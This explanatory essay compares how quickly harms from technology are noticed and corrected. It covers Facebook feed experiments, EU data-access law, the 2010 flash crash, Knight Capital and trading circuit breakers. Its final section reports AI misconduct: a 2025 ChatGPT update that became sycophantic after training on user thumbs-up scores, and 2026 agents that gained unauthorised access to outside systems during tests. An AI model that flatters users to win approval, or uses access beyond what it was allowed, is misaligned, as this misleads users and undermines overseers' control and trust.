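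Some publishers and political parties had complained to Facebook about the effect. But the public did not learn what the company's researchers had found until September 2021, three years and eight months after the change, when *The Wall Street Journal* published documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

The documents are better evidence of what Facebook suspected than of how much harm the change did. A political party's estimate of its own posts can't isolate the effect of the change, because politics was becoming more hostile for other reasons too. Still, Facebook could have investigated further with data it already had. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that technology companies routinely collect information about their users, so they may notice harm more easily than most industries. However, their scientists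 generally need permission to publish, as some researchers funded by the lead industry once did.

### A three-month experiment on the 2020 election

Meta gave outside researchers unusual access for one large project. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the ranked feed affected people's politics during the 2020 American election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group on each platform saw posts in chronological order, newest first, while the others kept the ordinary ranking.

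People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, their share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. They saw less from sources that shared their politics (48.1 per cent of content rather than 53.7), but also less from the other side (18.7 per cent rather than 20.7).

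Even so, their political attitudes did not change significantly. Their feelings about the opposing party, views on policy and knowledge of politics were similar to those of the comparison group. The researchers acknowledged that three months might be too short for an effect to appear.

Meta could reject a research proposal only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over the text, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

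The project's statistical standards could also make a harm harder to establish than a benefit. In a related experiment, people who left the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their co-authors note that this result would have been significant under the conventional test Meta's researchers had used to show that Facebook increased voting. It was no longer significant after the election researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. That correction is good practice, because testing many outcomes produces some false positives by chance, but it makes the two sets of findings hard to compare.

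### Sixty-three changes during the experiment

Facebook changed its ordinary feed during the experiment. Around the election on 3 November, it began making 63 emergency "break glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes affected the comparison group, and the 2023 article did not mention them.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues looked for the effect in a dataset that Meta had provided for research. The dataset recorded how often users had viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. They classified a source as untrustworthy if a rating service gave it a mixed or low score for factual reporting. After the election, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent and stayed lower until early March 2021. The results were similar with a second service's ratings.

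Guess and colleagues had found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 per cent lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the same amount of chronological content. If the emergency changes had lowered the ordinary feed's figure by 24 per cent for the whole experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22 per cent. But the changes began about 40 days into the 90-day experiment. If they affected only the last 50 days, the figure would have been about 68 without them, and the gap about 32 per cent.

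On these assumptions, the emergency changes account for between a fifth and nearly half of the gap, so the ordinary feed would still have contained less untrustworthy material than the chronological one. The estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and because nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect. A surge in false election stories could also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

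The finding is a bigger problem for the claim about political attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Facebook had deliberately made calmer for more than half the period, so it cannot show how the usual ranked feed would have compared. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of late 2020, but readers could not have known from it that the ranking had changed partway through. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, part of an exchange with one of Guess's co-authors, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

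*Science* published the original article in July 2023, 31 months after the experiment ended. It published the criticism in September 2024, 14 months later and less than two months before the next presidential election. The journal's editors added an editorial because they wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter would provide, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

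The emergency measures seem to have worked, and the criticism's senior author applauded Facebook for them, according to University College Dublin. But Facebook could withdraw them as easily as it had introduced them. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said the company withdrew them for the sake of growth.

### What feed experiments can show

Even if Facebook had not changed its ranking, the experiment might have missed some of the feed's effects. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that researchers can learn little about the effects of changing everybody's feed by changing the feeds of scattered individuals.

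In an earlier Facebook experiment, a message let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 by influencing the friends of people who saw it. A study that counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

Influence between friends also blurs the comparison between groups. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the ranked feed and shared. The ranked feed also affects what people write. If a Polish party posts more attacks because Facebook rewards them, its followers will see those attacks in either feed. To limit this problem, companies sometimes put whole clusters of connected users in the same group when they test their products.

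Another problem is that removing a cause may not reverse its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this with asking experienced users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would forget very little, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing.

These are strong reasons not to treat the 2020 result as proof that the feed is harmless, but much weaker evidence that it does harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the errors generally to make effects look too small, but they do not calculate by how much, and the true effect may also be small. They recommend longer experiments on whole groups, combined with observational studies that rest on different assumptions.

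### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers have since found ways to test feeds without asking the company. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to stay on one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

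Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved some political opinions to the right. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 8.7) and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

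This asymmetry could explain why the 2020 experiment, which only turned the ranking off, found no change in attitudes. On X, the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. However, users who had chosen the chronological setting before the experiment may differ from those who kept the default, and some of the asymmetry could come from those differences rather than the order in which users saw the feeds. If the effect persists, restoring an old feed would not fully correct the harm from a new one.

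Other researchers reorder posts themselves with a browser extension, a small program that changes what a website displays. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used one on X with 1,256 people. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democracy. After a week with fewer of these posts, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while a week with more of them made another group about 2.5 degrees colder. The effects are small, and chance could account for much of their apparent size, but the result is more convincing because they went in opposite directions.

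Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit. They assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts and reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees over about six months. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported somewhat worse experiences. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones.

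An open platform gives researchers more control. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, researchers built three ranking systems and randomly assigned 2,000 politically committed users to them for eight weeks, according to Northwestern University (2026). Compared with a chronological feed, the system that ranked posts by expected engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the 2024 election and by nearly 80 per cent after it. Northwestern University's *Detox for social media* reports that it also made users worse at judging social norms. The experiment shows clearly what such ranking promotes, but the researchers' system may differ from those that Meta and X use.

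Avoiding the platform does not necessarily make publication much faster.

| Experiment | End of experiment | Publication | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, with Meta | December 2020 | July 2023, journal | 31 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | September 2023 | February 2026, journal | 29 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | August 2024 | November 2024, preprint | 3 |
| Stray and colleagues | February 2025 | March 2026, preprint | 13 |

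Gauthier and colleagues submitted their article about 15 months after the experiment, and it appeared 14 months later. Piccardi and colleagues released their results much sooner by posting a preprint, a version that had not yet gone through journal review. The independent experiments do more to stop a company from choosing the questions than to speed up the writing and checking. Researchers also can't reorder posts that the platform never sends to a user's browser, and a change to the company's website may break the extension.

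### Acting before the evidence is complete

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest attributed her death to depression and the negative effects of online content. According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to provide data about what she had seen in her last months.

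Orben and Matias describe a cycle that keeps research slow. Companies underfund safety research, so the work falls to university scientists who lack money and data. Those scientists cannot produce strong evidence in time, and without it governments struggle to regulate. Companies then have even less reason to fund the research, and they can cite the lack of evidence as a reason to wait. Products that change every week make this worse, because a careful study may be out of date before it is finished.

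They propose several ways to break the cycle, according to a University of Cambridge summary. Public registries would collect reports of harm, as they already do for car crashes. Scientists would begin testing safer designs while they were still investigating the cause. Panels of experts or affected people would decide how much evidence was enough to begin testing. They would require less if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests, which would reduce the advantage companies now gain from secrecy.

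Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, supports a related idea, a "bad if true" list of possible harms. Harms could be listed before anyone had confirmed them, so scientists would know what to study first and companies would have time to prepare a remedy.

A registry would probably work better for rare, visible injuries like those from thalidomide than for hidden ones like those from leaded petrol. A feed's effects on political attitudes are also hard for individual users to notice, so detecting them would still require experiments.

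The main objection is that weaker standards produce more false alarms. Suppose scientists investigate 100 possible harms, of which 20 are real. Under a strict standard, they identify 60 per cent of the real harms and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest, which gives 12 correct warnings and 4 false ones. Under a weaker standard, they identify 90 per cent of the real harms but wrongly flag 25 per cent of the rest, which gives 18 correct warnings and 20 false ones.

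Whether six more correct warnings are worth 16 more false ones depends on what happens after a warning. A false alarm does little harm if it leads a platform to test a calmer feed on volunteers for a month, but it may deprive millions of people of something useful if it leads a government to ban the product. Orben and Matias mainly want a lower standard for starting tests, which is much easier to defend than a lower standard for permanent rules. But a politician under pressure may not distinguish between the two, and being named on a public list could damage a company before anyone had checked the claim.

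Speed can also damage the research itself. Chin (2025), who studies how courts and lawmakers use science, says that society "does not need heaps of low-quality science". Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that research on young people's mental health online has repeatedly had the same weaknesses, and that fixing them is the best preparation for studying AI. Careful methods are not enough, though. The researchers who ran the 2020 experiment registered their plans in advance and recruited thousands of people, but they could not make Facebook keep its ranking constant.

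### Access to data under European law

Independent researchers lost important sources of data just as they needed them more. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. In August 2026 Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, in a multi-billion-dollar settlement. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work.

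The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to some of this data. Article 40 applies to services that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. These services must share data with researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children. Researchers can request public data directly, but they need a national regulator's approval for internal data, and the detailed rules for those requests took effect only in October 2025. The European Commission keeps adding services to the list, including Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

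A legal right to data does not guarantee useful data. The law does not define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by offering ready-made, anonymous totals. Such totals may show how many people viewed a post but not what one teenager saw over a month. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference that Article 40 is helpful but imperfect, and that whether the law as a whole has improved matters is still unclear.

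The law also requires large platforms to publish yearly assessments of their own risks, which outside auditors review. These reports are long and legalistic. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes an AI tool that searches them and links each answer to a page. The tool should make a company's statements faster to find, though it can't supply information the company left out.

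Enforcement has been slow so far. The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine was the first decision of its kind under the law. The Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). That was 31 months after the investigation began, as long as Guess and colleagues took to publish. X is trying to overturn the fine, and the American government has announced it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

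Bagchi and colleagues could check the 2020 experiment only because Meta had shared data on which links people viewed. By September 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset for two years. They want platforms to disclose major ranking changes as they make them. If researchers can see every post but do not know that the ranking changed on 3 November, they may mistake the effect of that change for a shift in what people wanted to read.

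## The 2010 stock market crash and automatic trading halts

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Computer programs did much of the trading in this "flash crash", and a computer at a futures exchange stopped the worst of it by halting trading for five seconds. Stock and futures exchanges keep a record of every order, so regulators could reconstruct the crash almost second by second, whereas researchers who study Facebook's feed often cannot find out what the company changed or when. Markets have had machine-speed decisions for longer than most fields, and their main defence is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move beyond a preset limit.

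### From 2:32 to 3:00 on 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Prices had been falling all day because investors feared a debt crisis in Greece. By 2:30 p.m., there were far fewer offers to buy than in the morning.

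At 2:32 an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. In the previous year, it had taken the company more than five hours to sell that many contracts. This time the company used a program with a target selling rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes.

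The seller's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, so if its sales led to more trading, it sold faster. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. At about 2:41 they began selling, often to one another, which raised the volume. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000 in a minute, the program sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has arrived. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

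The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes from 2:41 and another 1.7 per cent in those 14 seconds. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, told a Senate committee that the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from 0.25 points to 6.5 for less than a millisecond. This set off an automatic five-second pause at 2:45:28.

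During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute them, according to IFM (2011). The rule was meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When trading resumed, buyers appeared and the price began to rise, even though the investment company's program kept selling until about 2:51. The price might have recovered anyway, but it had been falling until the pause and did not go below that level for the rest of the day.

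Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Some trading firms' programs had shut down because the prices looked wrong, and often the only orders left were placeholders, such as a bid of one cent, that nobody had expected to be used. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in the worst-affected shares, but other exchanges did not have to follow. CME Group reports that New York slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and that 83 seconds later the shares traded elsewhere at $39.37, down from about $60. Less than two minutes after New York slowed trading in Accenture, its shares traded at one cent. CME had an interest in showing that its market recovered first, but the times support its point that a halt on one exchange can send orders to another with worse prices.

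At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. By 3:00 most shares were back near their earlier prices. The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, so someone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. Because the exchanges set this threshold afterwards, a trader who bought during the panic, and so helped to stop it, could not know which purchases would stand.

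### The dispute over the cause

News outlets widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. By the time the E-mini hit its low, the seller had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the more than 80,000 sold by all longer-term investors combined.

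*The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides based on the exchange's own records of who traded, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded in the same way as on the previous three days. But behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day can still deepen a fall when buyers are scarce, and these firms were selling at the same time as the large investor. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes several market-wide explanations, including one in which traders learn from prices. When trading in one asset thins out, traders learn less from its price, so they also withdraw from related assets and make those prices less informative too.

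In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. He probably added to the selling pressure on 6 May, but he had switched his program off about five minutes before the low, and he had used the same method on many days without a crash.

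The staff report took almost five months, and economists still argue about its conclusions. This did not prolong the crash, because the exchange could stop trading without knowing the cause. Thalidomide and leaded petrol, by contrast, continued to harm people during the years it took to trace the cause.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. On 1 August 2012 it lost $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years.

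In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the whole order had gone through. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

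When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customers' orders over and over because it received no signal that they were complete. Knight turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened. From 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and people generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The monitoring screen sounded no alarms, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

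Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the system. Its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight noticed the harm early but spent most of the correction lag tracing the cause, which it could have done after disconnecting the system.

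The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. At that average pace, a working limit would have stopped the trading in about one second.

The law already required such a limit. Since July 2011 the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have controls that reject mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they met the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the system that sent orders malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data, and the firm fixed only that problem.

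The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Knight needed $400 million from investors within days to survive and merged with another firm the following year. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### Three kinds of limit

Two weeks after the flash crash, the SEC told Congress that it was working with exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. A trial version began that June. If the price of an S&P 500 share moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every exchange. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, so regulators designed a replacement that prevents such trades.

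The replacement, called Limit Up-Limit Down, gives each share a price band. For most large companies during most of the day, the limits are

average price over the last five minutes × (1 ± 0.05).

If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at one edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a share can still fall a long way, but it can't go from $60 to $39.37 in a minute or two.

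Market-wide circuit breakers had existed since shortly after the crash of 1987. They did not halt trading on 6 May because the Dow fell less than the required 10 per cent, and even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered a halt so late in the afternoon. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and based them on the broader S&P 500.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
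| Price band | An order outside the band for one share | Blocks the trade, then pauses the share if needed |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | Stops all trading for 15 minutes, or for the day at 20 per cent |
| Pre-trade risk limit | A broker's orders exceed a preset amount | Rejects the broker's orders before they reach the market |

Price bands would have restrained only part of Knight's trading, because the price moved by more than 10 per cent in just 37 of the stocks it traded heavily. The limit inside the firm matters because a firm can lose a large amount of money even when prices stay fairly normal.

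People took years to agree on these rules, which a machine can apply in milliseconds. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) appeared nine months after the crash and was only advisory. WilmerHale's *Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee Recommends Transformative Market Changes* describes the proposals as substantial changes to widespread practices. The price bands and new market-wide thresholds took effect in April 2013, almost three years after the crash.

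### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening after Chinese shares collapsed. The price bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they couldn't work out what the basket was worth, because many shares were paused or not yet open. Some funds fell more than 20 per cent below the value of their holdings, and many paused, reopened at a poor price and paused again.

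The bands stopped shares from trading at a cent, and most prices recovered within the hour. But the bands halted each security separately, even though the securities' prices depended on one another. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause so that a price can move further before triggering another pause.

The market-wide breaker was first triggered under the new thresholds in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Europe and America. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. Trading resumed in an orderly way, and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. On three of the four days, the index closed lower than where it had paused. These further falls do not mean that the breaker failed, because a halt is meant to stop a panic or a malfunction, not to hold up prices, and investors had good reason to think that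 companies were worth less.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both limits. On Thursday it reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second within about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

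The limits were so close together that they gave people a reason to sell. Once the index had fallen 5 per cent, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so before it fell another 2 per cent, and each sale brought the closure nearer. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had predicted this in a theoretical paper in 1994, and researchers call it the magnet effect. In the American system, the second halt comes six percentage points after the first and lasts 15 minutes, so a seller who doesn't sell in time loses much less.

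Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The magnet effect can't explain the whole fall, but the speed of Thursday's second drop is hard to explain without it.

### Halts in South Korea and AI traders in 2026

South Korea's exchange has used its market-wide circuit breaker unusually often this year. On 29 July it stopped trading for 20 minutes after the main index fell more than 8 per cent, the eighth such halt of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Another followed on 15 October (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026). News reports blamed the July fall on doubts that technology companies' spending on AI would pay off, and a June fall on strong American jobs figures, which had raised expectations of higher interest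 rates (The Irish Times, *Circuit breakers triggered as South Korean market craters nearly 9%*, 2026). Nobody has established that automated trading caused any of these falls.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they all reacted in the same way, and that this might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The evidence so far is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than human subjects did. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings when shown them. Most of this research uses simulated markets or a single firm's system, and none of it records how agents at different firms affect one another in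 a live market.

### Trading ten times a second

Circuit breakers slow automated trading only in an emergency. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed slowing it by a tenth of a second all the time.

The problem they wanted to solve arises because exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose the E-mini's price jumps in Chicago, so a fund in New York that tracks the same index is briefly too cheap. A firm that has offered to sell the fund at the old price sends a message to cancel its offer, while ten equally fast firms send messages to buy. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first, so the seller has only a one-in-eleven chance of cancelling in time. To cover its losses, the firm charges a little more on every trade.

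Budish and colleagues found that such opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from each one hardly changed. Faster machines had changed who earned it. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that shortened the round trip for data by about three milliseconds.

Under their proposal, the exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then carry them out together at a single price. The seller would usually have time to cancel. If it failed to, the firms that wanted the cheap shares would have to outbid one another. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond of a 100-millisecond batch, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time.

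Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the cost of these races using 43 days of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including messages that arrived too late to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. There was about one race a minute for shares in each of the hundred largest companies, and the winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading in those shares and cost investors about £42 for every £1 million traded. That is tiny for any one investor, but it comes to about $5 billion a year if share markets worldwide resemble London's, which is a large assumption.

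Exchanges have shown little enthusiasm for trading in batches. They earn money by selling faster connections, and an exchange that switched on its own might lose business to rivals that traded continuously. Taiwan's exchange, which had long traded in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Batches a tenth of a second apart would also leave far too little time for a person to intervene. They would make speed less profitable, but they would not stop a fund from selling $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price.

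### Which other fields could use a halt

Trading halts work partly because a price is a clear, immediate signal that something may be wrong, and everyone has agreed in advance how far it may move. An exchange can then stop everyone at once, and if it acts too late, it can cancel some of the trades. Halts also cause little delay. A circuit breaker stops trading only on bad days, and then for 15 minutes, whereas a handgun waiting period delays every buyer.

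Few of the other cases have all these features.

| Case | Limit set in advance | Who could stop it | Reversible | Early signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Yes | The exchanges | Often | Price |
| Software packages | No | The registry | The update, but not a theft | Sometimes |
| Robodebt | No | The department | The debts, but not the deaths | Unanswered letters |
| Facebook's feed | No | Meta | The ranking, perhaps not its effects | None agreed |
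| Thalidomide | No | Companies and governments, country by country | No | Birth defects, months later |
| Leaded petrol | No | Governments, country by country | Mostly not | None that people could see |

A halt like the E-mini's would have come too late for the people already harmed by leaded petrol and thalidomide, and nobody had a number that could have triggered one. An automatic halt would have suited Robodebt much better. The department could have decided in advance to stop if fewer than half of the people it wrote to made contact. Only 40 per cent did in its 2015 pilot, so this rule would have stopped the scheme before the full rollout. Pausing the letters for a few months would have delayed the collection of some real debts, at little cost.

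But the department wanted the money, and it would have been responsible for stopping itself. Knight was in the same position, and its own limit failed because nobody there had connected it. The halt on 6 May worked because it belonged to the exchange, not to the trading firms. Facebook's emergency measures in 2020 resembled a circuit breaker, but the company decided when to start and end them.

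## AI developers in 2025 and 2026: how fast problems were found and corrected

Like Facebook, AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to withdraw a product. They can act quickly because a chatbot usually runs on the developer's own computers, so replacing the model there replaces it for every user. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, within five days. In 2026 OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were going where they weren't permitted.

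### Five days to withdraw a ChatGPT update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates and is a fairly frank account of the mistake.

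Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour by having it write many replies, scoring them and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 points on the main score and 4 on the thumbs score, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the thumbs score counts a fifth as much as the main one, the honest reply has the higher total, 8.8 to 7.8. If it counts three-fifths as much, the flattering reply has the higher total, 11.4 to 10.4. OpenAI believes something similar happened when it combined several changes that had each looked useful alone.

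Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But this test relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks that had helped make the model sycophantic, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update.

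Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that a whole section of OpenAI's specification for its models said they should not be sycophantic. Like Knight Capital's $2 million limit, this written rule was not connected to anything that could stop the launch. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over bad behaviour even when its metrics are good.

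Lawsuits over chatbots have moved much more slowly. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, almost two years after his death. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after he died by suicide that April at age 16. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility.

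Raine died two weeks before the faulty update, so withdrawing it could not have helped him. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company could correct a sudden change in five days because it had a better version to go back to. If the older version also flattered people, though less, the milder problem would have remained.

### Two months to understand a warning

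Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems during internal tests. Engineers saw signs of trouble in May but understood their significance only after an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?*, which relies on a report by a UN scientific panel. One affected company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it could have reacted sooner to prevent that breach. The newspaper dates the breach to July, so OpenAI probably had some warning weeks earlier.

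Hundreds of millions of people could see ChatGPT's flattery and easily understand what was wrong with it. The early signs from the agents needed interpretation, and only people inside OpenAI could see them, but the company did not understand them quickly despite having full access to the evidence.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each case appeared in a single record, about one record in 35,000 contained a case, and an employee reading 100 records a day would need roughly 350 working days to find one. Anthropic could search much faster once it knew what to look for, but only because it had kept the records. OpenAI's disclosure shortened Anthropic's correction lag, which is a good reason to require such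 disclosures.

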